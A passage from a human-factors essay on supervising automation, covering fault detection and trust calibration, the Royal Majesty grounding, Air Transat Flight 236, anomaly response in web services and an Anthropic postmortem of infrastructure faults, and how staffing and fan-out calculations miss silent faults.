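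The comparison is rough, because it assumes that the aid's errors fell at random and that participants recognised all of them. For a 10-point loss, the fitted curve puts participants slightly ahead of the best possible count with the same false alarms, so the curve may be a little off, or the experiment may have spread the errors more evenly than chance would. Still, much of the difficulty seems to come from the evidence rather than the person. Better judgement would help a typical participant only a little over 100 trials. Agreeing on a criterion could help more, given how much people differed.

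More outputs would help too, but one operator may not see enough of them. Suppose each survey vessel also has software that marks wrecks and rocks in the sonar images, and the operator verifies 20 marks an hour from one vessel. Verifying 217 marks takes about 11 hours, or nearly three four-hour watches. If the operator verifies only one in five of these marks, it takes about 54 hours. If each operator starts a fresh mental count, none of them will have enough evidence. Operators can solve this by keeping a tally and passing it from watch to watch.

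If the same software runs on all four vessels and the station verifies 20 marks an hour from each, the combined tally reaches 217 in under three hours. Pooling the marks works for a fault that affects all the vessels, such as a bad software update, but if only one vessel has a fouled sonar, marks from the three healthy ones would dilute the evidence.

### How people estimate an aid's reliability

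Most people do not judge reliability by keeping a count. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models of how they do judge it, using data from 240 students in three earlier experiments. The students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each decision, they learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and they depended strongly on whether the adviser had just been right.

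One simple model of this behaviour is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. The estimate is a running average, like the survey operator's sense of normal.

The model that fitted best overall, and in seven of the eight conditions, has two such averages, one slow and one fast. In this model, the person normally relies on the slow average but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition that began at about 90% reliability, the learning rates averaged 0.03 for the slow average and 0.35 for the fast one, and the threshold averaged 31 percentage points. With these values, if both averages are at 90% and the adviser makes an error, the person's estimate falls to 87%. After a second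 error in a row, the person switches to the fast average and the estimate drops to 38%. After one correct answer, the person switches back to the slow average and the estimate rises to 85%.

Someone who learns this way reacts to errors that come close together, but the reaction soon fades. A fall from 90% to 85% mostly adds isolated errors. The slow average would eventually reflect the fall, covering half of it in about 23 trials. But at that learning rate, the average also varies by nearly 4 points either way when nothing has changed, so a 5-point fall is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

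The two-average model did not describe everyone. In one condition, the adviser's reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 decisions and then recovered. Among the students in that condition whose data clearly favoured one model, a model in which the estimate of reliability never changed fitted 47% best. These students heard after every decision whether the adviser had been right, and operators who have to find that out for themselves have less to learn from.

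Trust can be just as slow to change. In the experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the aid's initial reliability affected participants' trust in it, but later changes in reliability did not. Their trust stayed out of step even though they received immediate feedback and their own performance changed with the aid's reliability.

Other research, including *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, finds that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect perfection and so give the aids' errors too much weight. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid. They used the aid too little, and those with the most reliable version fell furthest short of the best possible performance.

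Operators can still miss a decline, because judging how reliable a system is and noticing a change in its reliability are different skills. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) assesses both the sensitivity and the calibration of people's estimates, and varies how much experience they have with the system and how noticeable its errors are. Poor calibration can hide a fault. An operator who believes that a 90% reliable aid is right 80% of the time will see nothing wrong when it falls to 85%. A general sense that the software "makes mistakes" therefore gives little protection. The operator needs a record of its normal error rate and a current count to compare with it.

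### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The weather was clear and the officers believed they were 17 nautical miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from Bermuda in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

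About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver began to come loose, and within another 20 minutes the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed and ignores sideways drift. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small type. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat.

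The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the dead-reckoned position as if it came from satellites. Its alarm for bad position data compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once both were calculated from the same compass and speed readings, they agreed, so the alarm did not sound.

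Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for about 33 hours at an average of half a mile an hour, or about 16 m a minute. This was five times as fast as the survey vessel drifted. As on the survey vessel, the display showed the ship on its line throughout.

The ship carried an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which uses land-based radio stations. The navigator expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to agree to within a mile near Bermuda, and more closely near the US coast. If the drift was steady and the officers had treated a gap of 3 miles as decisive, they could have caught the fault after about six hours, with 27 hours to spare.

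The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since a steady drift would have put them about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C was faulty and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

Several other signs contradicted the display, most of them in the last four hours.

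| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 13:12 on 9 June | "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS receiver | Officers copied positions from the receiver every hour and testified that they never saw the letters |
| 18:45 to 19:20 on 10 June | A radar target near where the lane's first buoy should be, with sun glare hiding it from view | The chief officer took it for that buoy, because the time, bearing and distance all fitted |
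| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, on the port side | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing more |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the lane's second buoy | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | The second officer took manual control, and the ship grounded five minutes later |

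The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the buoy the chief officer expected. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers, which ships in the lane cannot normally see. The second officer said he had reported seeing the next buoy, although he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and because perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. The NTSB's account does not give his reasons for ignoring the lights or the water.

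The crew had to weigh every sign of a fault against a convincing display. The map on the radar screen showed the ship on its track, the hourly positions on the paper chart agreed with the map, and the position alarm was silent. None of these independently confirmed the ship's position, although they looked like three separate pieces of evidence. The map and the chart both repeated the GPS receiver's output, and the alarm compared that output with a near-copy of itself.

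The officers' experience probably made the display more convincing. The NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable GPS service, they may have thought a second source unnecessary. They had seen the GPS fail briefly before, when something blocked or disturbed the satellite signals, but those failures usually set off the position alarm and made the map jump around the screen. They therefore had good reason to expect an alarm and a jumping map when the GPS failed, and could easily assume it was working when they noticed neither. The letters "SOL" and "DR" had also appeared during each of these failures, and the NTSB thinks the officers may have learned to pay them little attention.

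No officer put the signs together. Suppose that the unconfirmed buoy, the red lights, the missing buoy and the white water were each only five times as likely on a ship off its track as on one in the lane. If the signs were independent, they would multiply the odds of a fault by 5⁴, or 625, turning the survey vessel's starting odds of 600 to 1 against a fault into roughly even odds. The red lights alone deserved far more weight than a factor of five.

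The signs were also divided among several people. When the chief officer handed over the watch at 20:00, he did not mention that he had never seen the first buoy with his own eyes. The captain repeatedly phoned or visited the bridge and asked about both buoys, but nobody told him about the lights, and the second officer misled him about the second buoy.

The pattern is easier to see once the outcome is known. The officers met these signs one at a time, among the ordinary events of a calm evening. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond to a radio call from fishermen who had noticed a cruise ship in an odd place, because the call was not urgent and gave a position 17 miles from where he thought he was. But the missing buoy mattered even without hindsight, since the second officer testified that he had found the lane's buoys both by eye and by radar on earlier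 passages. The NTSB blamed the grounding on his inaction, the officers' over-reliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, and the design of the bridge equipment and procedures.

The cruise line already had a rule that could have prevented the accident. Its written procedures listed not sighting a navigation mark by the expected time as a reason to call the captain. Such a rule sets the criterion in advance, so an officer does not have to decide at 21:30 whether a missing buoy is worth a call.

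A survey station could have a similar rule. If a check is more than 75 m out, the operator immediately repeats it against another mark, and if the second reading is also more than 75 m out in the same direction, they stop the vessel. Counting error in one direction only, as before, noise on a healthy vessel produces a reading this large in about one check in 160, and two in a row in about one check in 26,000. With four vessels, each checked every 20 minutes, the rule would cause a needless stop about once in 2,200 hours. It would stop a vessel that is 90 m off at about 48% of checks, and one that is 120 m off at about 87%. The operator must follow the rule even when the chart shows the vessel exactly on its line, because the chart always shows this during this fault.

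## Finding the cause once something seems wrong

The two-reading rule stops a survey vessel before anyone knows why its position is wrong. Without such a rule, the operator has to find the cause while the vessel is still moving. So far we have allowed 20 minutes for this and five for stopping the vessel, which gives the operator a 68% chance of recognising the drift in time at a 20-minute check interval. If finding the cause takes 40 minutes instead, the operator has to recognise the drift by minute 55, only 25 minutes after it first becomes clear. The chance of doing so is:

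1 − exp(−25 / (2 × 20)) = 46%

Lengthening the check interval from 20 to 36 minutes would do the same damage.

### Diagnosis in a running system

A supervisor has to explain a fault while the system runs and the fault gets worse, so conditions can change between one test and the next. The researcher David Woods and his colleagues call this work anomaly response. Grayson (2020), in *Cognitive work of hypothesis exploration during anomaly response*, describes three activities that happen at the same time. People keep updating their list of odd findings, they propose and test explanations, and they change their plans to keep the system safe while they are still unsure.

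Responding to a problem can interfere with diagnosing it, because each action can change the evidence. Suppose a survey operator halves a vessel's speed to gain time. If a compass bias or a fouled speed sensor is causing the drift, the position error will grow half as fast, because both faults add a fixed error for every metre travelled. If the satellite correction is slowly going wrong, the error will grow as fast as before. An operator who works this out beforehand can use the result to narrow down the cause, but one who doesn't may mistake a slower drift for a sign that the fault is clearing up.

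Grayson studied four incidents at companies that run large web services, using the engineers' chat messages from the time. In one incident, the search system, the data caches, the monitoring charts and the public website all became slow before dawn. The engineers first tried switching between two groups of servers, without success. Some then blamed the caches, whose connections were failing, while others suspected the network. Using traffic figures that the others couldn't see, a network engineer ruled out the caches and found that the link between two data centres was full. About an hour into the incident, someone remembered that the company had rerouted its backups over this link earlier that week, which had caused no trouble until the weekly backup began.

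In another incident, a small share of requests disappeared before reaching the servers, too few to trigger the usual alerts. The engineers suspected a recently added rule that diverted some traffic to test machines. They removed the test machines, but the errors continued. A network engineer then found an older rule, reactivated by the new one, that was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. The errors stopped once the engineer removed both rules, but the group never established why they had interacted.

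In both incidents the effects appeared far from the cause, and nobody could see the whole system. The engineers gave priority to recent changes, which is a sensible place to start but makes an older cause harder to find. But they dropped explanations that failed, and what they learned from one often helped with the next. Allspaw found a similar habit in a 2015 thesis on outages at an internet company. According to the summary in *Trade-offs under pressure* (Colyer, 2020), the engineers looked for evidence to confirm or refute every explanation they stated, and checked the result of every corrective action. Both studies cover only a few incidents, and a chat log contains only the ideas people chose to write down.

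### Air Transat Flight 236

An airline crew over an ocean cannot stop and has fewer people to ask. On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon at night with 306 people on board. A week earlier, mechanics had replaced its right engine and fitted a fuel tube and a hydraulic tube that did not match. The tubes rubbed together, and at 04:38 the fuel tube began to leak. *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by Portugal's accident investigation agency, the GPIAA, reconstructs what followed.

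The leak grew over the next hour from half a tonne to about 13 tonnes an hour, five times what one engine burned. Fuel on its way to the engine cools the oil, and the extra flow to the leak cooled it too much. The pilots' first clue came around 05:00, when they noticed that the right engine had less oil than the left, and then that the oil was colder and at a higher pressure. Their manuals did not describe this combination. The pilots suspected faulty indications and radioed the airline's maintenance centre.

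Meanwhile, an automatic fuel transfer masked the loss. Between 05:11 and 05:30, the fuel computer moved 3.2 tonnes from a tank in the tail to the right wing, where fuel was leaking. A green message was displayed during the transfer. The same message appears on normal flights, though not usually for 19 minutes at that stage. The pilots did not recall seeing it. The GPIAA's main estimate is that the transfer delayed the first fuel warning by about 15 minutes, which is roughly how long 3.2 tonnes lasts at 13 tonnes an hour. Elsewhere, the GPIAA puts the delay at about 25 minutes.

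The warning appeared at 05:33 as a white advisory, which did not call for immediate action. The right wing held three tonnes less fuel than the left, and the pilots took this for an ordinary imbalance. At 05:36, working from memory, they opened the crossfeed valve, which connects the two sides, and switched off the right wing's pumps so that both engines drew from the left wing. The written checklist tells pilots to use a different procedure if they suspect a leak. The open valve let the left wing's fuel flow to the leak as well.

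The pilots noticed only then that the aircraft had about 11 tonnes of fuel left, at least seven tonnes less than planned. They checked the fuel records and the engine readings and found nothing wrong. At 05:45, they turned towards Lajes in the Azores. Cabin crew looked for fuel leaking from the wings but saw none in the dark. The pilots came to believe that a computer was misreporting the fuel quantity.

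The right engine stopped at 06:13 and the left at 06:26, about 65 nautical miles from Lajes. The captain glided the aircraft to the runway and landed 19 minutes later. Eighteen people were injured in the evacuation, two of them seriously.

Ignoring the imbalance would have been safer than correcting it. The GPIAA calculated that if the pilots had left the crossfeed valve closed, the aircraft would have landed at Lajes with about 3.9 tonnes of fuel in the left wing. Even after opening the valve, they could have arrived with the left engine running if they had closed it before 05:54.

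### The evidence the pilots had

Fuel remaining plus fuel used should equal the fuel at take-off. The airline's procedures required pilots to check this sum at each waypoint. The pilots had last checked the fuel at 04:58, when less than a tonne had leaked. The leak rates in the GPIAA's timeline imply that the sum was 3.5 tonnes short by about 05:18, a quarter of an hour before the advisory.

Either a leak or a faulty gauge would leave fuel unaccounted for, so the sum could not distinguish between them, but the pilots' own actions could. The table gives the GPIAA's estimates of how fast the left wing lost fuel.

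| Period | What the pilots had selected | Loss from the left wing |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 to 05:36 | Each wing feeds its own engine | 2.6 tonnes an hour |
| 05:36 to 05:54 | Left wing feeds both engines | 18.9 tonnes an hour |
| 05:54 to 05:59 | Right wing feeds both engines | None |

From 05:36 to 05:54, almost all the aircraft's fuel loss came from the left wing. When the pilots reversed the pumps, the right wing began to lose 20 tonnes an hour. The loss therefore depended on which pumps were running. A faulty gauge in one wing would not cause this pattern. Neither would a hole in the right tank, where the pilots thought any leak would most likely be, because it would have kept draining that tank regardless of the pumps. The fuel had to be escaping between the pumps and an engine.

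This is much easier to see in a table than it was in the cockpit. The GPIAA worked out the rates afterwards, but the pilots saw only changing digits. To work out the rates themselves, they would have had to write down the quantities in each wing, wait a few minutes and subtract, all while planning a diversion.

Outside advice did not help. At about 05:59, the maintenance centre asked whether the left engine might be leaking, and the captain switched back to the left wing's fuel. The GPIAA estimates that the left wing lost 11.2 tonnes an hour from then until the right engine stopped, which means that wing was feeding the leak again. The GPIAA nevertheless describes the change as momentary and of little consequence.

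Another crew, flying a Virgin A340 in June 1997, did identify a fuel leak. Eighty minutes after leaving London, the pilots noticed a large difference in fuel between the wings. They watched it for 15 minutes, compared the fuel remaining with the fuel the engines had used, concluded that the aircraft was leaking and turned back. They could not tell whether the leak was in a tank or an engine, but they knew enough to choose a safe response.

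### A similar symptom with a different cause

In February 2005, an A340-600 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines over the Netherlands, about 11 hours after take-off. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2007), the pilots first suspected that a leak had emptied the tank feeding that engine. When another engine began to fail a few minutes later, they correctly responded by opening all the crossfeed valves, and the second engine recovered.

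The fuel was on board but in the wrong tanks. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) explains that the main fuel computer had failed and had stopped moving fuel into the inner tanks that supply the engines. Failures in its data connections also kept the warning system from alerting the pilots in time. FlightGlobal reports that the pilots had seen a fault message for one of the two fuel computers soon after take-off, then no more warnings. The centre tank stopped supplying the inner tanks three hours into the flight, about eight hours before the engine lost power. The pilots tried to move the fuel by hand, but the display did not show that it was moving, so they diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines.

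Training every crew to suspect a leak would have helped the A330 crew but misled this crew, who had a failed fuel transfer. Crews can tell the two faults apart by checking the total fuel quantity, which falls short of the expected amount in a leak but not in a failed transfer.

### Fixation and cognitive lockup

Fixation means keeping an explanation after the evidence has made it unlikely. After the right engine stopped, the Air Transat pilots still thought the fuel readings might be wrong. This explanation was hard to reject partly because a computer fault could explain any reading, so no reading could rule it out. The pilots could have tested a more specific explanation, such as "the right wing's gauge is reading low", by checking whether the left wing's reading stayed normal.

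The GPIAA attributes the pilots' persistence partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports a belief and to examine contrary evidence more sceptically. It also suggests that people prefer a gamble to a certain loss. The captain had considered the leak procedure, but he thought it would require a descent to 20,000 feet, which would certainly have reduced the aircraft's range. If the readings were wrong, staying high would do no harm.

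The pilots also had no training in fuel leaks, and no warning mentioned a leak. In 1997, the crew of an Air France A320 considered a leak as a possible explanation for missing fuel but opened the crossfeed valve anyway, because the imbalance procedure required it. One engine stopped before they landed. Since two crews made the same mistake, the procedures and training probably matter more than the judgement of particular pilots.

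Cognitive lockup is staying with one problem while neglecting others that may be more urgent. A person can do this even when their explanation is correct. *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* reports a ship-control experiment at the Dutch research institute TNO in which participants supervised four independent subsystems and had to request information to diagnose each fault. While diagnosing one fault, they generally stopped monitoring the rest. Stabilising the other faults first would have given them more time for every diagnosis, but they tended not to interrupt a search they had begun. Individuals varied widely in how they worked.

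Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, gave 39 maritime students a similar task in which some alarms were false. The false alarms changed how often students looked at each subsystem and made them take longer to solve problems. The students again tended to deal with disturbances one after another. This is especially harmful when a fault spreads, because someone who treats each disturbance separately may miss the cause they share.

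Finishing one job before starting the next is often efficient, so whether lockup does harm depends on how soon the other problems need attention. Suppose a survey operator has just begun a 40-minute diagnosis on one vessel when a check on another shows an error of 240 m. At 3 m a minute, the second vessel will reach the shoal in 20 minutes. The operator must begin stopping it within 15 minutes, so it would run aground if they finished the diagnosis first. Interrupting the diagnosis would delay it by about five minutes, plus the time the operator needs to recall where they left off.

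In a second experiment, Kerstholt and Passenier compared two diagnostic aids with 30 maritime students. With the interactive aid, students entered the symptom values themselves before receiving advice. The automatic aid told them the correct action directly. Both aids gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic one. Perhaps entering the values made them read the symptoms and understand why the advice fitted. Without the aids, the two groups later performed equally well, although the interactive group searched in a more structured way.

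### Three overlapping faults in an AI service

The pilots had one fault to explain. When several faults overlap, each can make the evidence about the others harder to interpret, and fixing one may not end the symptoms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case in the company's service, which answers requests with its Claude language models.

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and by late August the company had opened an investigation, which found three faults in the systems that run the models.

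| Fault | Effect | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Fix released 4 September, after 30 days, and in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Output corruption | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September, after 8 days |
| Compiler | The software that chooses each next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for the Haiku 3.5 model and 12 September for Opus 3, after about 10 and 18 days |

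The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16%. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. The reports also conflicted, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

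Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which would hide them in a test that scores only the final result. A rough calculation shows why a fault that affects few requests is hard to detect. Suppose a model fails 10% of test questions when they are routed correctly and 50% when they are misrouted (both figures are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.3%, and a test would need about 79,000 questions for that rise to reach three standard deviations. If 16% are misrouted, the failure rate is 16.4%, and about 200 questions are enough. Even then, the test works only if its questions are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously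 on the live service to catch such faults.

User reports came from the live service, but they did not point to any single cause because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the failures harder to find and reproduce.

An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the root cause, which exposed the deeper fault. This fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so looking for it could make it disappear.

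Anthropic kept revising its diagnosis after it had announced repairs. *9th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic listed two faults and said both were resolved. Three days later, the company added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Its account of 17 September listed three faults. All of this comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures or rule out further causes.

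### Finding the cause in time

The survey operator gains most by stopping the vessel before diagnosing the drift. The operator can then recognise the drift as late as minute 95, because diagnosis no longer uses up the time margin. The table shows the chance of recognising the drift in time if the operator has a 50% chance of recognising it at each look.

| Check interval | Stop first (5 minutes) | Diagnose for 20 minutes, then stop | Diagnose for 40 minutes, then stop |
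|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | 89% | 71% |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 68% | 46% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 53% | 34% |
| 60 minutes | 42% | 31% | 19% |

These figures assume that a stopped vessel is safe. In a current it would keep moving, so it might have to anchor or head for deep water. The operator should save the readings before acting, because stopping the vessel will change the symptoms.

In a software service, undoing a recent change can serve the same purpose. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. The crew of an aircraft over the ocean has no equivalent option, so they should prefer an action that does little harm under any explanation they still consider possible. On the A330, leaving the crossfeed valve closed was safe whether the fuel was leaking or the computer was wrong, while opening it was safe only if there was no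 leak.

If a position check is 90 m out, for example, the operator should first make sure the vessel is safe, then write down the possible causes and what they would expect to see if each were the real one.

| Possible cause | Check against a different mark | Direction of the error | Another vessel using the same satellite correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck charted in the wrong place | Error disappears | Any | Normal, except at the same wreck |
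| Compass bias | Error remains | To one side of the track | Normal |
| Fouled speed sensor | Error remains | Ahead or behind | Normal |
| Bad satellite correction | Error remains | Any | Same error |

An operator who suspects the compass might check another mark, find the same error and take it as confirmation, even though it only rules out the badly charted wreck. Checking the direction of the error and whether another vessel is normal would distinguish the remaining three causes. If the error is diagonal and other vessels are normal, the compass and the speed sensor may both be at fault. An operator who had considered only one cause at a time would probably miss that combination, much as the pilots in the icing experiment settled on a jammed elevator or runaway trim.

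A list of possible causes may omit the right one, which is one reason to bring in someone else. In both web incidents, progress came from a network engineer who could see what the others couldn't. According to Colyer, the psychologist Gary Klein says that teams have a wider range of attention and expertise than individuals and can work in parallel. But a newcomer with little information can make things worse, as the maintenance centre's question to the Air Transat captain shows. The newcomer should see the readings and the actions taken so far, and offer an explanation before hearing which one the operator favours.

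Help also takes time to arrive and to understand the situation. If a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to catch up, as Bainbridge's operators did, a survey operator who struggles alone for half an hour before calling will get help too late for a vessel that is still moving. The operator would do better to call as soon as the second bad reading comes in, and can cut other work until help arrives. *Approaching Overload* (Grayson, 2019) lists four ways people and automation cope with too much to do: they drop tasks, do them less thoroughly, bring in more resources or postpone work to a quieter time. The operator can usually postpone sonar analysis, but not position checks on the other three vessels.

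## Deciding how many people are needed

When a survey operator calls for help after a second bad reading, someone who is awake, free and familiar with the vessels has to answer. Whether anyone can depends on how many vessels each operator supervises, how many operators share a watch and who is on call, all of which the owner decides long before a problem develops. Owners tend to base these decisions on the routine work, because they can count it.

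### The usual sum

Engineers often start from fan-out, the number of autonomous systems that one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is roughly how long the operator then spends getting it going again, including the thinking. Each robot takes up this share of the operator's attention:

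interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a survey vessel runs for 12 minutes before it needs a new route or a decision about its sonar, and the operator needs 3 minutes to deal with it. Each vessel then takes 3 minutes of the operator's time in every 15, so one operator can handle five vessels, a fan-out of five. The operator attends to them in turn and gets back to the first just as it runs out of instructions. This schedule leaves no time for position checks. Neither the 12 minutes nor the 3 minutes accounts for them, because nothing prompts the operator to make them.

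The calculation also assumes that two vessels never need the operator at once. In practice, they sometimes do, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions should include these waits, partly because they could lead to a system failure. A simple correction is to add the average wait to the interaction time. With an average wait of 3 minutes, the fan-out falls from five to three (12/6 + 1).

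The wait depends on the number of vessels. The table comes from a standard queueing model in which the two times vary randomly around their averages of 12 and 3 minutes. The last column gives the time needed to check every vessel's position once every 20 minutes, if each check takes one minute.

| Vessels | Average wait for the operator | Operator's free time in an hour | Time needed for checks in an hour |
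|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 minutes | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 minutes | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 3.7 minutes | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 9.8 minutes | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |

Requests arrive unevenly, so the operator has some free time even with five vessels, but not enough for the checks. With four vessels, the operator has time for both requests and checks, with about seven minutes an hour to spare. An operator with eight vessels who made checks only in free moments would reach each vessel less than once every four hours.

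A conscientious operator would take time from the sonar instead. Suppose they spend the same total time on checks with eight vessels as they did with four. The check interval doubles from 20 to 40 minutes. If each look still has a 50% chance of leading to recognition, the chance of recognising a drift in time falls from 68% to 43%. Even 43% is probably optimistic, because Olsen and Goodrich expect the interaction time to grow as well. Someone who supervises more robots has more to remember about each one and takes longer to resume where they left off.

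A more basic problem with neglect time is that it can miss silent faults. Olsen and Goodrich define it by how effective the robot appears at the moment, and they warn that this appearance can be badly wrong, since a robot closing fast on its target may be heading into a dead end. Similarly, a vessel with a drifting position estimate keeps up its speed, appears on the chart to follow its line, and collects sonar data. A trial that timed how long vessels work acceptably would record nothing unusual until one ran aground.

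The usual ways of measuring fan-out have the same flaw. Experimenters either add robots until the team's output stops improving, or give a person too many robots and count how many are working at any moment. Either method could lead an owner to assign more vessels than anyone can check.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In their study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out. Operators waste attention if they return to a robot too early and leave it idle if they return too late. If the robot has a silent fault, an operator who overestimates how long it can manage alone may also find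 that it has run aground.

The same calculation gives high numbers for AI agents that work for long stretches. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent works for four hours before it hands something back, and its supervisor needs ten minutes to review the result. The fan-out is 25. If the supervisor also wanted to spend ten minutes of every hour reading each agent's work, 25 agents would need 250 minutes of reading an hour, which is full-time work for more than four people. As agents become able to work longer without help, one person can keep more of them busy, but checking each one takes no less time.

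### What a second watcher adds

If a busy operator checks each vessel only once an hour on average, they have a 31% chance of recognising a drift in time. Adding a second person who checks equally often, but at other times and with their own judgement, raises the chance to 53%. If the two always check at the same moment, the chance is 43% when they judge separately and 31% when they always reach the same conclusion.

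Adding watchers is an expensive way to make up for rare checks, even if the watchers are fully independent. It would take seven people each checking once an hour to pass 90%, and one person checking every nine minutes would do as well. Before adding people, an owner should therefore ask whether some of the operator's other work could be reassigned.

A station that adds a second operator can divide the four vessels between the two or have both check all of them. The choice matters if people stick to their first judgement. The table assumes that dividing the vessels cuts the interval between checks from 20 minutes to 10, and that if both operators check all four, each operator checks each vessel every 20 minutes.

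| Arrangement | Each look judged afresh | Each person keeps their first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, four vessels | 68% | 45% |
| Two operators, two vessels each | 89% | 49% |
| Two operators, both checking all four | 89% | 69% |

If an operator has already dismissed a bad reading as noise, checking again sooner hardly helps, but another person might interpret it differently. The 69% figure assumes that the second person judges the reading independently. If the two operators always agreed, it would fall back to 49%.

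People who work together have many reasons to agree. When the officers of the *Royal Majesty* handed over the watch, they also passed on a belief about the ship's position, and the airline pilots in Jarvis's study neglected the same instrument. A second watcher is more likely to disagree if they use different evidence, such as the wreck's sonar image, which the first operator did not use, and write down their verdict before hearing the first one. The station should also measure whether the first operator starts to rely on the second. If each checked half as often because the other was there, once every two hours, the chance would return to 31%.

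Besides helping to monitor, a second person may have specialist knowledge, like the network engineer in the web companies' incidents, and may challenge the first explanation. A second operator can also attend to the other three vessels while the first diagnoses a problem. During a 20-minute diagnosis, each of those vessels has about an 81% chance of needing a route or a decision. An average workload figure doesn't reflect these benefits, so an owner who removes a person because the workload looks light may not notice the loss until something goes wrong.

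### The case for a smaller crew

There are still good reasons to want fewer people. Filling one more seat at the survey station day and night takes 168 hours a week. If each person works 40 hours, that requires 4.2 more people, plus cover for holidays and sickness. On a ship or spacecraft, every extra person also needs food and a bed, and is put at risk.

Larger groups also spend more time coordinating, since three people can form three pairs but six can form 15. *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (Adhicary, Baral and colleagues, 2026) describes the team behind software that searches detector data for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. The team solved problems faster when it gave each one to a named person instead of sharing it among several, especially if that person had fewer other duties at the time. This is one project's experience, with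 no controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to add people every time a problem comes up.

Automation can also remove work that once justified a larger team. The gravitational-wave team wrote a program called Sherlog that searches the logs every day for failures that set off no alert, reports stalled jobs and shuts the analysis down before weekly maintenance. People used to do these tasks by hand. For the faults it covers, such a program is more dependable than a tired person, who may forget to check.

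A smaller crew may also get some of its former support remotely. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Shively, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) describes an airliner with one pilot on board, helped by software and a dispatcher on the ground. In its scenario, the software detects a fuel imbalance and alerts both people. The pilot asks the software for a diagnosis, and it reports a leak in the left tank. At the pilot's request, it opens the crossfeed valve and feeds both engines from the left side. The dispatcher then plans a diversion, which the pilot inspects and accepts.

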